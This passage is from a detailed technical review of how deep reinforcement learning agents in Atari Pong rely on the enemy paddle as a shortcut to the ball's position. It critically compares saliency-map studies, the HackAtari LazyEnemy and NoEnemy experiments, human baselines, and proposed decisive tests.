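3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, compresses the negative values and stretches the result to the size of the screen.

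As a formula, with ELU as the function that compresses negative values:

map_a = ELU(Σ_k α_k × L_k)

Suppose one filter outputs 2 at the ball and has a weight of 0.5 for "down", and another outputs 2 at the enemy paddle and has a weight of 0.4. The map for "down" then shows 1.0 at the ball and 0.8 at the enemy paddle. Both objects raise the score for moving down, but the map doesn't show whether the network uses the enemy paddle to find the ball or to aim a shot past the opponent.

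Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a perturbation method based on blurring. They blur a small round patch of the current frame, run the network again and compare the new outputs h′ with the original ones:

S(i, j) = ½ × Σ_a (h_a − h′_a)²

Here (i, j) is the centre of the patch. They repeat this at every fifth pixel across and down, which gives 256 patches on their 80 by 80 frames.

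The importance map records the size of a change in the agent's outputs but not its direction. For example, if the outputs for "up" and "down" are 2.0 and 0.5, and a blur over the ball changes them to 1.0 and 1.0, the importance of that spot is ½ × (1.0² + 0.5²), or 0.625. If the blur had changed them to 3.0 and 0.0 instead, the importance would also be 0.625, although the first change removes the agent's preference for "up" and the second strengthens it.

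The blur also leaves the object where it is. Greydanus and colleagues describe the blur as making the policy less certain of the ball's location. To find out whether an agent follows an object, a researcher has to move the object and see whether the agent's choice of action changes in response.

### What the Pong maps showed

Delfosse and colleagues made importance maps for a PPO agent and several DQN agents, including some with a different activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input). The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This seemed consistent with good play, because a player must track the ball and its own paddle to return a shot, and the enemy paddle to choose a shot the opponent will miss. But the same kinds of agent failed when the enemy paddle was invisible.

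Delfosse and colleagues conclude that these results cast doubt on the faithfulness of such maps, but the maps may have been accurate. The simple policy from the previous section splits its weight evenly between the ball and the enemy paddle. Its output changes when either object or the agent's own paddle changes height, so an accurate map would highlight all three. Such a policy could still fail without the enemy paddle. If the maps were accurate, the mistake would be taking a highlighted ball as evidence that the agent could play from the ball alone.

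Other researchers' maps of Pong agents looked quite different. Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that beat the computer in over 95% of games, often with a "kill shot" that the computer could not return. As the ball approached, almost nothing in their maps was important except the agent's own paddle, and after the kill shot, the importance centred on the ball. This made them doubt their earlier impression, from watching the agent play, that it was luring the enemy paddle to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. They concluded instead that it had learned a precise series of moves and had overfitted to this particular opponent.

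Weitkamp and colleagues compared their perfect agent with one that had trained for only 500,000 frames and averaged a return of 14.99. One of the researchers played a game by hand, and they computed both agents' importance maps on frames from that game. In several frames, the less-trained agent's maps focused on the ball as the agent moved up to meet it. The perfect agent did not seem to react to the ball most of the time.

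The paper also includes a Pong map that highlights both paddles and, faintly, the whole field except the ball. It lists this map among its method's failure cases, as a seemingly ambiguous result that could still indicate some pattern. An agent that placed its paddle by watching the enemy's might well produce a map like this. One frame cannot establish that the agent did so, but of the published maps, this one looks most like what the shortcut would produce.

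| Agent | Method | What the maps highlight |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and DQN agents (Delfosse and colleagues) | Not named in the captions | Ball and both paddles |
| Strong agent (Greydanus and colleagues) | Blurring | Own paddle as the ball approaches, then the ball after the kill shot |
| Half-trained agent (Weitkamp and colleagues) | Grad-CAM | Ball, in several frames |
| "Ambiguous" example (Weitkamp and colleagues) | Grad-CAM | Both paddles and, faintly, the field, but not the ball |

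Delfosse and colleagues say their maps are in line with those of Weitkamp and colleagues. This is only partly true, because the earlier paper describes no Pong map that highlights all three objects.

### Why the maps disagree

Different importance-map methods can highlight different objects, even for the same agent. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) applied several gradient methods to an agent playing Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. For the part of the network that chooses actions, Grad-CAM highlighted the ball and the paddle, while a variant strongly highlighted only the ball. Two other methods gave values too faint to see without amplification.

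Greydanus and colleagues also studied a different agent, one with a memory that carried information from frame to frame, but their method blurs only the current frame. If the memory already held information about where the ball was going, blurring the ball in one frame would change the agent's output little. They tested the memory separately by shrinking its values by 1%, and the output changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They warn that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

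The ball may also look faint because it and the enemy paddle give overlapping information about height, though nobody has tested this on this agent. When the blur hides one, the network may still get the height from the other. Both could then look unimportant even if the agent needs at least one.

The moment in the rally also matters, as the change after the kill shot shows. The stage of training may matter too, but the two papers report opposite trends. Weitkamp and colleagues found that the fully trained agent reacted less to the ball, while Greydanus and colleagues found that importance shifted slightly towards the ball during training.

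### Checking a map by experiment

Greydanus and colleagues did show that a map can expose a shortcut. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that revealed an expert's most likely move, and trained agents to predict that move. Control agents saw random hints instead. The two kinds of agent looked the same in play, but their maps clearly differed. Of 31 students who judged a pair of Breakout agents, 35.5% correctly chose the control agent as more robust before seeing the maps, and 58.1% did so afterward.

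That test was easier than Pong because playing well doesn't require looking at the top of the screen, so importance there is suspicious in itself. In Pong, even a good player has reason to look at the enemy paddle, so importance on the paddle isn't enough to raise suspicion.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers used such maps to explain game-playing agents. Of the 46 claims it found in 11 papers, only three came with further experimental evidence. The untested claims it lists include four that Greydanus and colleagues made about Pong, including that the agent had overfitted to its opponent.

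Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, importance maps often highlight a tunnel through the bricks, and researchers had taken this to mean that agents aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel sideways. If agents were aiming at tunnels, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel unchanged, but its strength and pattern varied with the tunnel's position.

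Their experiment with Amidar, a maze game, is closer to the Pong case. The importance maps often rated the displayed score as highly as the player's own figure. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways, such as freezing it or resetting it to zero at intervals. The changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, yet the importance of the score over time stayed close to the original pattern. The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, but they gave almost no indication of which changes would hurt its play most.

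Atrey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use these maps to form hypotheses, then test those hypotheses by experiment. In Pong, which they did not study, the equivalent experiment is to make the enemy paddle move independently of the ball and watch what the agent does.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) take the same position in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the importance of all the pixels in each object and average the totals over 50 inputs, so that agents can be compared by numbers instead of by eye. They report that these profiles differ between learning algorithms. They also state that a profile alone cannot establish whether the policy uses a feature, so they combine profiles with tests of behaviour.

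Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues could verify their maps only where they had planted the feature themselves. Nobody knows the true reasons for an ordinary trained network's decisions, so there is nothing to check its maps against. Maier and colleagues therefore rebuilt the Atari console as software that lets gradient methods trace how the screen depends on the game's memory and program. Comparing the resulting maps with the console's known workings may show which map methods are reliable, but it doesn't reveal how a trained Pong agent makes its decisions.

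### Was the problem previously unknown?

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Neuwirth and Riley, 2021) reported a very similar failure three years before Delfosse and colleagues described the Pong misalignment as "previously unknown". The failure occurred in a version of Pong that Neuwirth and Riley wrote themselves. They wanted an agent that visitors to an exhibit could play against.

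Their agent was a small network, with one hidden layer of 200 units in the basic version, and its input was the difference between successive frames. They trained it against two hand-written opponents:

- The *partially tracking* opponent followed the ball when it was coming towards it and moved up or down at random when the ball was going away.
- The *consistently tracking* opponent followed the ball all the time.

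The agent never scored more than 15 points in a game against the partially tracking opponent, even after 10,000 rounds of training. It often reached the winning score of 21 against the consistently tracking opponent after about 6,000 rounds. But when the agent trained against the consistently tracking opponent then faced the partially tracking one or a person, it did no better than random moves.

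Neuwirth and Riley state that the computer opponent in the standard Atari environment behaves like the opponent of theirs that consistently tracks the ball. The fragile agent was therefore trained in the condition that resembled Atari Pong.

They suggest that the agent was using the opponent's paddle as "an additional indicator of ball position". The design fits this explanation well. The partially tracking opponent moves at random when the ball is heading for the agent, so its paddle stops indicating the ball's position when the agent needs that information.

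However, the experiment does not isolate the cue. A new opponent also returns the ball differently and leads to unfamiliar situations, which Neuwirth and Riley mention as a reason for poor results against other opponents. They did not hide the paddle or examine what the network responded to, and they give no scores for the matches the agent lost.

They also made the ball easier to see, reasoning that this could help the agent in the same way as a reliable opponent's paddle. With a ball 6 pixels wide (8 according to a figure caption) instead of 2, the agent outscored all their other agents and could compete with a person. This supports the idea that a hard-to-see ball encourages reliance on the paddle, but they don't make clear which opponent this agent trained against. If it was the partially tracking one, the agent never had a reliable paddle to copy.

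It is therefore too strong to call the shortcut "previously unknown". Delfosse and colleagues do not cite two relevant earlier papers. Neuwirth and Riley had already published the suspected cause and a failure consistent with it. Greydanus and colleagues had argued in 2018 that an agent in the original game was overfitted to its opponent, though they attributed this to a memorised series of moves.

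The 2024 paper found the enemy paddle's position in the decision path of an agent trained on the original Atari game, whereas earlier researchers had only inferred a cause from behaviour or importance maps. It also measured how closely the enemy paddle follows the ball, tested several kinds of agent with that paddle hidden, and trained an agent that could not use any information about it.

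## What happens when the enemy paddle is hidden or stops following the ball?

Most agents that win at ordinary Pong lose badly when they can't use the enemy paddle as a guide to the ball, either because it is hidden or because it stands still while the ball approaches the agent. When the paddle stood still, five of six deep agents went from winning to losing by 13 to 18 points, while the sixth, IMPALA, still won.

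### Changing the game through its memory

The source code of the Atari games is proprietary, so researchers cannot edit the rule that moves the enemy paddle. The software HackAtari (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead changes a game by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. It relies on earlier work, including OCAtari, that identified which memory cells hold which properties of the objects on the screen. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, so writing a 0 into each cell turns every car black. HackAtari can write values at every step or only when a game restarts, and it can also replace the reward.

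Pong stores the height of the enemy paddle in two memory cells, 21 and 50. Writing a new height into cell 50 has no lasting effect, because the game overwrites the value at the next step without using it. Writing to cell 21 changes how the paddle behaves.

To make LazyEnemy, the software also has to detect which way the ball is moving. The 2024 version compares the ball's position with its position one step earlier. If the ball is heading for the agent, the software puts the enemy paddle back at the height where it hit the ball. Blüml and colleagues describe a simpler method, which reads the cell that controls the ball's horizontal speed and, while the value is positive, overwrites the enemy's height with its previous height. With either method, the enemy paddle stands still until the agent returns the ball and then follows the ball as usual. The two methods may differ when a serve goes straight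 to the agent before the enemy has hit the ball, but neither description covers that case.

NoEnemy hides the enemy paddle but doesn't change its behaviour, so the paddle still returns shots. Delfosse and colleagues do not explain in the SCoBots paper how they hid it. The HackAtari paper's list of Pong changes includes the lazy enemy and four ways of making the ball drift, but no hidden enemy.

### One frame in three versions of the game

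The invented frame used earlier shows how the two changes affect an agent that copies the enemy paddle. The ball is at (98, 126), moving right and down at equal speed, the agent's paddle is at height 96, and the enemy paddle is at (16, 124). If the ball has flown straight since the enemy hit it, it has moved 98 − 16 = 82 pixels both right and down, so the enemy hit it at height 126 − 82 = 44. In LazyEnemy, the enemy paddle would still be at height 44 instead of 124.

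| Version | Height of the enemy paddle | Gap between the paddles, as the SCoBot receives it | Is the gap above 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 124 | 28 | Yes |
| LazyEnemy | 44 | -52 | No |
| NoEnemy | 124, but hidden | 0 | No |

The ball is 30 pixels below the agent's paddle in all three versions, so the right move is always down. A policy that follows the ball makes that move in every version. A policy that tries to stay level with the enemy paddle moves down in the original game and up in LazyEnemy. It stays still in NoEnemy because a gap of zero also means that the two paddles are level.

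The zero in the last row assumes that the object extractor reports the hidden paddle as missing. OCAtari reads positions from memory, so if the researchers had only painted the paddle in the background colour, the extractor might still have reported its vertical position and the SCoBot could have kept playing normally. Since the unguided SCoBots' performance collapsed on NoEnemy, the paddle had probably disappeared from their list of objects as well as from the screen.

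A pure copier should therefore do worse on NoEnemy than on LazyEnemy, and the published scores follow this order. On NoEnemy it never moves, so its 16-pixel-high paddle meets only about one ball in ten, since the ball may arrive anywhere in a 156-pixel range. On LazyEnemy it waits at the height where the enemy hit the ball, so it can still return flat shots.

### With the paddle hidden

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents and unguided SCoBots on the original game, then tested them on NoEnemy without further training. Both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play.

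Hiding the enemy paddle lowered the returns of the two kinds of agent by about 37 and 38 points, from 16.4 and 17.2 in the original game. The worst and best possible returns are only 42 points apart.

These losses are approximate because Delfosse and colleagues report the drop in a chart and in words. Their table of scores covers only the original versions of the games. They also ran LazyEnemy, but in the text they describe only the drop on NoEnemy.

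DQN agents showed similar drops in performance. One easily beat the enemy in the original game but could not return the ball when the enemy paddle was hidden. This version, called NoEnemy, was still playable, since a SCoBot that had never received the enemy paddle's position could play it.

The later HackAtari experiments and the study by Blüml and colleagues used only one altered version of Pong, LazyEnemy, so the NoEnemy result comes from the SCoBots paper alone.

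### With the paddle standing still

In the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the original game with three random seeds and measured their average return over 30 games. They say in one place that training lasted 10 million frames and in another that it lasted 10 million steps, which would be 40 million frames if each step covers four frames, as is usual.

These agents' average score fell from 16.0 in the original game to -12.6 on LazyEnemy, where random play averaged -20.1. That is roughly the difference between winning 21 to 5 and losing 21 to 8.

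Raw returns make the size of such a drop hard to judge, because even an agent that does nothing useful scores about -20. Blüml and colleagues therefore measure each agent's margin over random play in the same version of the game:

margin = agent's return − random return

change = (margin in the variant − margin in the original) / margin in the original

The HackAtari paper gives no return for random play in the original game, so this calculation uses the -20.7 from the SCoBots paper. The margin over random play was 16.0 + 20.7 = 36.7 points in the original game and -12.6 + 20.1 = 7.5 points on LazyEnemy, a drop of about 80%.

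In LazyEnemy, the PPO agents lost four fifths of their advantage over random play but still won about eight points a game. Delfosse and colleagues write in the HackAtari introduction that hiding the enemy or changing its behaviour makes agents "incapable of catching the ball". That claim is too strong for LazyEnemy, because an agent can hardly win eight points without returning the ball.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests what share of balls the agents still hit. It assumes, as in the earlier estimate, that six of the paddle's 16 pixels produce a steep shot and that the enemy misses 78% of steep shots. It also assumes that the ball is equally likely to hit any part of the agent's paddle. The agent then wins the point on about 29% of the balls it hits, so a return of 16.0 requires hitting about 93% of balls and a return of -12.6 requires hitting about 58%. The 58% is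 probably too high, because a lazy enemy starts out of position and should miss more shots.

The calculation also shows that the return drops sharply as the agent misses more balls. An agent that hits half the balls loses by a wide margin, because a miss ends the point and most hits only prolong it.

### Six deep agents

Blüml and colleagues extended the test to six learning methods. They trained the PPO agents themselves and took the others from public collections. The DQN, MDQN and C51 agents came from a collection released in 2022, two years before the Pong shortcut was reported, so nobody had selected or tuned them with the shortcut in mind. According to the paper, the agents for all six methods trained on the original game for 200 million frames, ten times as many as the agents in the SCoBots paper.

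Each agent played 30 games per version. The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results so that a few unusual games have little influence. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The last column is calculated from the rounded scores using the formula above, with a random-play score of -20.6 in both versions.

| Agent | How it learns | Original | LazyEnemy | Change in margin |
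|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Estimates the future reward of each action | 19 [17, 19] | -15 [-17, -12] | -86% |
| MDQN | Adds a term to DQN that discourages overly certain choices | 20 [18, 20] | -16 [-18, -12] | -89% |
| i-DQN | Learns a chain of estimates, each the target for the next | 19 [19, 20] | -18 [-19, -17] | -93% |
| C51 | Estimates a distribution of future rewards instead of an average | 5 [4, 6] | -13 [-15, -8] | -70% |
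| PPO | Adjusts the probabilities of actions in small updates | 18 [14, 19] | -15 [-17, -13] | -85% |
| IMPALA | Collects play from many parallel copies for one learner | 9 [7, 11] | 6 [1, 10] | -10% |

For five of the six, the drop is far larger than the uncertainty in the scores. The weakness is therefore not limited to PPO or to agents the Darmstadt researchers trained.

Longer training did not remove the shortcut either. The PPO agents in the 2025 study trained several times as long as those in the 2024 study, but they lost about 85% of their margin on LazyEnemy, compared with 80% for the earlier agents. The two studies used different averages and possibly different networks, so the small difference means little. But if long training on the original game reliably taught agents to follow the ball, the later agents should have done much better. This fits the earlier argument that the reward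 only weakly pushes a policy to rely on the ball instead of the enemy paddle.

IMPALA is an exception. Its two confidence intervals overlap, so the scores do not clearly show a drop. Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents fail on simplified games and rely on shortcuts "regardless of the algorithm", but their IMPALA results in Pong do not support this.

They give two explanations for why IMPALA holds up better across their games. In one passage, they emphasize the network's architecture. In another, they credit the training method, including its parallel data collection, smoother updates and correction for experience gathered by an older version of the policy.

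The Pong scores could help to choose between these accounts, but the paper is inconsistent about which network the PPO agents used. The main text says that every deep agent except IMPALA used the standard 2015 network, while an appendix says that the PPO agents used an IMPALA-style network. If the appendix is right, an IMPALA-style network is not enough to protect an agent, since PPO lost most of its margin with one. If the main text is right, the network could still be the reason.

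IMPALA also needed different software, so Blüml and colleagues evaluated it on a separate machine. Training both methods with both networks and testing all four combinations in the same software would separate these possibilities.

The two agents that lost the smallest share of their margin, IMPALA and C51, were also the two weakest players of the original game. Perhaps agents gain the last few points in ordinary Pong by fitting this opponent's habits more closely. Six agents are too few to establish such a pattern, and C51 still lost 70% of its margin.

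### The same method with a simpler picture

Blüml and colleagues also tested PPO agents whose input emphasised the objects on the screen. One received images with everything but the objects masked out. Another received binary masks, which mark where the objects are without showing their colours. Both inputs presumably still showed the enemy paddle, since it is one of the objects.

| PPO agent | Original | LazyEnemy | Change in margin |
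|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screen images | 18 | -15 | -85% |
| Object masks | 18 | 12 | -16% |
| Binary masks | 19 | 12 | -18% |

Both masked agents played the original game as well as the ordinary PPO agent and still won comfortably when the enemy paddle stood still. An agent can therefore see the enemy paddle, train with PPO on the same reward, and still depend on that paddle much less.

The reason is unclear. Pong's background is already nearly plain, so removing it should not make the ball much easier to find. The masks may make the small ball stand out more, which would fit the suggestion that agents rely on the enemy paddle when the ball is hard to see. The agent with binary masks also trained for only 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so the two agents differ in training length as well as input. Training the ordinary agent for 40 million frames and testing it on LazyEnemy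 would show how much of the difference comes from training length.

### Is LazyEnemy a harder game?

A drop in an agent's score is less informative if the altered game is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore focus on simplifications, meaning changes that do not make people play worse. If people do as well as before but a trained agent does much worse, difficulty is a poor explanation for the agent's drop.

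LazyEnemy should be easier than the original game, judging by the geometry. Suppose the enemy hits the ball at height 60 and the agent returns it from height 130. In the original game, the enemy paddle has followed the ball and is already near 130, but in LazyEnemy it is still at 60, 70 pixels away. At its average speed in JAXAtari, 1.75 pixels per frame, the paddle needs about 40 frames to reach the height of a ball travelling horizontally, so the agent should win more points with ordinary shots.

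Random play gives little sign of this. Blüml and colleagues measured a random agent's score as -20.6 in both versions, but a random agent seldom returns the ball, so it can hardly benefit from an opponent that is out of position.

Training agents on LazyEnemy is a better test. In the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on LazyEnemy from the start. These agents averaged 18.1 on it (standard deviation 4.4), while agents that trained and played on the original game averaged 16.0 (standard deviation 3.4), so the two scores are about equal. C51 agents also learned to play LazyEnemy well.

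While the ball approaches, the frozen enemy paddle shows where the ball started but not where it is going. An agent that averages 18.1 must get the direction from something else, most likely the ball itself. A deep agent can therefore see the ball well enough to win, and the ball's flicker does not force it to use the enemy paddle.

Delfosse and colleagues do not report how the agents trained on LazyEnemy play the original game. An agent that followed only the ball should do about as well there.

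Two studies had people play both versions:

| Study | Original | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| HackAtari paper, mean ± standard deviation | -13.7 ± 2.3 | -12.2 ± 6.4 |
| Blüml and colleagues, mean with 95% interval | -15.2 [-18, -10] | -12.2 [-17, -6] |

The HackAtari study was small, with at least three people playing each game. They practised until they felt comfortable, played the original for five minutes and then switched to a variant they had never seen.

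Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 games, and 160 completed the study. They excluded some participants, including those who had stopped playing or reported technical problems. They give the number who remained as 128 in two places and 134 in another, with at least eight people per game. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and its variant for another 15. The study paid £7, plus a bonus of up to £3 depending on scores.

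In the 2025 study, people's margin over random play rose from 5.4 points in the original Pong to 8.4 in LazyEnemy (about 55%). In the HackAtari study, it rose from 7.0 to 7.9 (about 13%). Both increases are small compared with the spread of the scores, and everyone played the original version first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. These results are good evidence that LazyEnemy is not much harder for people, but they do not show that it is easier.

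The human players were also poor at Pong, losing by 12 to 15 points in both versions. The usual human reference score of 14.6 comes from professional game testers. On the human-normalised scale, the online participants would score only about 16 in the original game.

As a result, most of the deep agents did not play LazyEnemy much worse than people did. The 2024 PPO agents averaged -12.6, almost the same as the -12.2 of the people in that study, and IMPALA did far better, with 6. The change made no clear difference to the people, who had played poorly before it too, but most of the agents had been winning easily and fell to about a beginner's level.

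### Pong beside the other games

Blüml and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 17 Atari games, with one to four variants of each, and every type of agent lost a significant part of its score. People improved on 13 of the 15 games in the human study. The SCoBots with decision trees lost least, about 20% overall and less than 30% on nine of those 15 games. IMPALA stayed above the professional human reference on average across the variants but lost more than half its margin on ten of the 15 games. It kept most of its score in Pong, although that score was below the human reference even before the change.

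## How much do the score drops prove about what the agents track?

The score drops show that most deep agents need the enemy paddle to behave as it did in training, but not that these agents ignore the ball. An agent that mostly follows the ball could also fail when the enemy paddle stands still. The evidence for the shortcut is stronger for SCoBots, whose decisions people can read, than for deep agents.

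### From one tree to other agents

The printed decision path covers one move by one SCoBot, but the collapse in the SCoBots' scores on NoEnemy suggests that the same rule mattered throughout the game. Deep agents' scores collapsed too, so Delfosse and colleagues concluded that these agents had the same problem.

That conclusion assumes that the same drop has the same cause. The two kinds of agent shared a game, a reward and a training method, but one kind received named coordinates and the other received pixels. Both fell to the level of random play, but this is weak evidence of a shared cause, because that level is close to the lowest possible score and almost any badly broken policy ends up there.

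Blüml and colleagues state as a fact that a deep PPO agent uses the enemy paddle to estimate the ball's height, but in the same passage they acknowledge that they cannot explain why a black-box network selects its actions.

### When the paddle disappears

In NoEnemy, a deep agent receives pictures with only one paddle, unlike any it received in training. Two recolouring tests by Blüml and colleagues show that networks can fail on unfamiliar pictures even when the game is unchanged. Random play scores about 1 in both recoloured games.

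| Change | PPO with screen images | PPO with binary masks |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → -1 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 |

The agents with colourless binary masks kept their scores, so the new colours caused the other agents' collapse. A deep agent that follows the ball might also fail on NoEnemy just because the picture looks unfamiliar.

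The comparison is inexact because the recolouring changed objects that the agent has to find, while NoEnemy leaves the ball and the agent's own paddle as they were. Some colour changes also do little harm. Painting every car in Freeway black lowered PPO's score only from 31 to 25. A better control for Pong would be to recolour the enemy paddle without hiding it. If the agent's score collapsed then too, its failure on NoEnemy would be weak evidence of the shortcut.

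SCoBots do not act on the image itself, but the zeros that replace a missing object's relations may still cause them to choose the wrong actions. A horizontal gap of zero would mean that both paddles are on the same side of the screen, which never happens in Pong.

The impossible horizontal gap between the paddles could disturb the small network inside a SCoBot. Paddles move only vertically, so this gap is constant during training, and its fixed value can become part of the network's calculation. The decision tree should not have this problem, because a test on a number that never changes cannot separate training examples.

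The vertical gap is more informative. Take the simple policy from earlier that splits its weight evenly between the ball and the enemy paddle. In the invented frame, the ball is 30 pixels below the agent's paddle. With the enemy's term set to zero, the policy computes

z = 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15

and still moves down, towards the ball. A SCoBot that combined the two cues like this would keep playing on NoEnemy. The unguided SCoBots did not, which suggests that they relied on the enemy paddle for most of their returns. A tree could also test the gap between the paddles first and never reach its tests on the ball, but that tree would still depend on the enemy paddle.

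### When the paddle stands still

LazyEnemy avoids both problems because the enemy paddle stays on the screen in its usual colour and in the SCoBot's list of objects. Delfosse and colleagues' HackAtari paper classes it among the variants that do not shift pixel values.

The positions in LazyEnemy are still unfamiliar, because the enemy paddle can be far from the ball's height and in training it was almost always near it. Any test that separates the paddle from the ball has this drawback. LazyEnemy therefore rules out a missing paddle as the cause of the failure, but it doesn't rule out a general weakness with unfamiliar positions.

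LazyEnemy also can't distinguish an agent that copies the enemy paddle from one that uses both cues. If the weights in the simple policy add up to 1, the agent's paddle settles at height

p = w_ball × b + w_enemy × e

and misses the ball's height by w_enemy × |b − e|. A 16-pixel paddle centred on p hits the ball if this error is below 8 pixels. The table shows what happens when the enemy paddle stays at the height where it hit the ball.

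| Weight on the enemy paddle | Error if the ball's height changes by 80 pixels | Largest change in height the agent can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 pixels | Any |
| 10% | 8 pixels | 80 pixels |
| 25% | 20 pixels | 32 pixels |
| 50% | 40 pixels | 16 pixels |
| 100% | 80 pixels | 8 pixels |

A policy that put three quarters of its weight on the ball and the rest on the enemy paddle would still miss every shot that changes height by more than 32 pixels. A real network is not a weighted average, but the example shows that an agent's score can drop a lot on LazyEnemy even if it relies fairly little on the enemy paddle. LazyEnemy is therefore a sensitive test for the shortcut, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much an agent relies on it.

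The PPO agents in the HackAtari paper still scored 7.5 points above random play on LazyEnemy. A pure copier could earn some of that margin by returning flat shots, and a policy that uses both cues could also return somewhat steeper ones. Recording which shots the agents return would help separate the two, because the predicted cut-off in the last column of the table is different for each mixture of cues.

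A good player also has a legitimate reason to watch the enemy paddle, which is to aim away from it. Losing that information should make an agent's shots less effective without stopping it from returning the ball. In the earlier rough calculation, an agent that wins 16 more points than it loses returns about 93% of balls. For its score to fall to -12.6 through bad aim alone, it would have to win the point with only about 3% of its returns, instead of 29%. Such a low rate is hard to believe against an opponent that starts out of position. On NoEnemy, a DQN agent also failed to return the ball at all, and the guided SCoBot wins without any information about the enemy.

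Aiming could still play a smaller part. An agent aims by shifting its paddle so that one end hits the ball, which leaves little room for error. If the size of that shift depends on the enemy paddle's vertical position, an unusual position could make the agent shift too far and miss.

A still opponent also changes the rest of the rally. It has further to travel after the agent's return, so it may hit the ball with a different part of its paddle and send back shots that the agent rarely faced in training. This cannot affect the first ball that the enemy sends over in a point, which should fly as in the original game, with only the paddle behind it behaving differently. Counting the agent's misses on those first balls would show how much of the drop comes from the frozen paddle itself.

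### Does an easier game settle the question?

Blüml and colleagues cite 2018 work by Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, who found that DQN agents did not carry their skill over to more complex versions of the Atari games they were trained on. Blüml and colleagues concede that such failures need not mean that an agent learned the wrong thing, since it may just adapt badly.

They respond by using simplified games. They argue that if people cope with the change and an agent does not, the agent must have been choosing its actions for the wrong reasons.

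An agent's score might drop because the game is harder, because the agent relied on a cue that no longer works, or because it handles any unfamiliar situation badly. People's scores help rule out the first explanation but not the third, because an easier game can be just as unfamiliar to a network. Blüml and colleagues say their method separates misalignment from a failure to adapt, but the same paper defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to simplified tasks.

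A game can also be easier for people without being easier for an agent. In the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo, a climbing game, and people's average score rose from 2,344 to 12,200. PPO agents trained on the original fell from 1,838 to 0, but agents trained on the easier version also scored 0. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents never encountered the reward for reaching the top. PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy win comfortably, so Pong does not have this problem.

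The people who tested Pong are weak evidence on the difficulty of LazyEnemy:

- **Sample size.** Both studies had few players per game, and the online study's interval for LazyEnemy allows for play slightly worse or much better than the average on the original.
- **Skill.** By the earlier rough calculation, the online players returned about half the balls, compared with more than nine in ten for a strong agent. A variant could be no harder for beginners and still be harder for a player who reaches long rallies.
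- **Learning during the test.** The online players saw about 54,000 frames of the variant and could adjust as they went, while the agents' policies were fixed. Comparing the agents with people's first few points on the variant would be fairer.

The PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy are better evidence, but their success does not explain why agents trained on the original fail.

Large drops are also common in the other games. PPO lost more than half its margin over random play in 11 of the 13 other games that people also played, and in eight of them it lost a larger share than in Pong. These figures are calculated from Blüml and colleagues' scores and leave out Bowling, where PPO barely beats random play even in the original. So PPO would probably have done badly on LazyEnemy whether or not it used the enemy paddle. Blüml and colleagues take the pattern to mean that agents learn shortcuts in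 most games, but it fits equally well with agents that do badly after almost any change.

Some of the failures look like plain brittleness. Moving the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one pixel, a change that people often don't notice, cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314. The same shift had no clear effect on PPO.

IMPALA kept most of its score on LazyEnemy, although it coped badly with changes to other games. Its score fell from 94 to -3 on recoloured Boxing and from 303 to 76 on recoloured Breakout. If general brittleness caused the other agents' drops in Pong, IMPALA should probably have failed there too. A better explanation is that it relied less on the enemy paddle than the other agents did, although this evidence comes from one agent type in one game.

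The shortcut therefore remains the most likely explanation for the deep agents' failures in Pong, mainly because of evidence other than the score drops. The enemy paddle follows the ball almost perfectly, and a SCoBot trained on the same game with the same reward used the paddle's position.

### Experiments that could decide

The most direct test is to move only the enemy paddle and record how the agent's choice of action changes. For a deep agent, a researcher would edit the paddle's position in all four stacked frames.

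In the invented frame, the ball is at height 126 and the agent's paddle is at 96. If the researcher moves the enemy paddle step by step from top to bottom, an agent that follows the ball chooses "down" throughout. An agent that only copies the enemy paddle switches from "up" to "down" when that paddle passes height 96, and one that weighs the ball and the enemy paddle equally switches at height 66. A brittle network would probably have no consistent switching point across frames. Moving only the ball would then show how much the agent relies on the ball.

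A second test sets the cues in conflict during play and measures where the agent puts its paddle. LazyEnemy already creates the conflict, so recordings of ordinary test games would be enough. Each time the ball arrives, the researcher notes the heights of the ball, the agent's paddle and the frozen enemy paddle, then fits

p = c + β_ball × b + β_enemy × e

where c is a constant offset. A large β_enemy means that the agent's errors lean towards the enemy paddle, as the shortcut predicts. General brittleness gives no reason for them to lean that way. An agent that loses by 15 points plays 27 points a game, so the 30 games that Blüml and colleagues ran for each agent contain about 800 points to measure.

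Researchers could also check whether the network represents the ball's height by training a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts that height from the network's internal activity. They would have to use frames in which the ball and the enemy paddle are far apart, because in ordinary frames a probe could succeed by picking up the enemy's height instead. Even a successful probe would show only that the network contains information about the ball's height. To test whether the policy uses it, they would have to alter the relevant activity and check whether the action changes.

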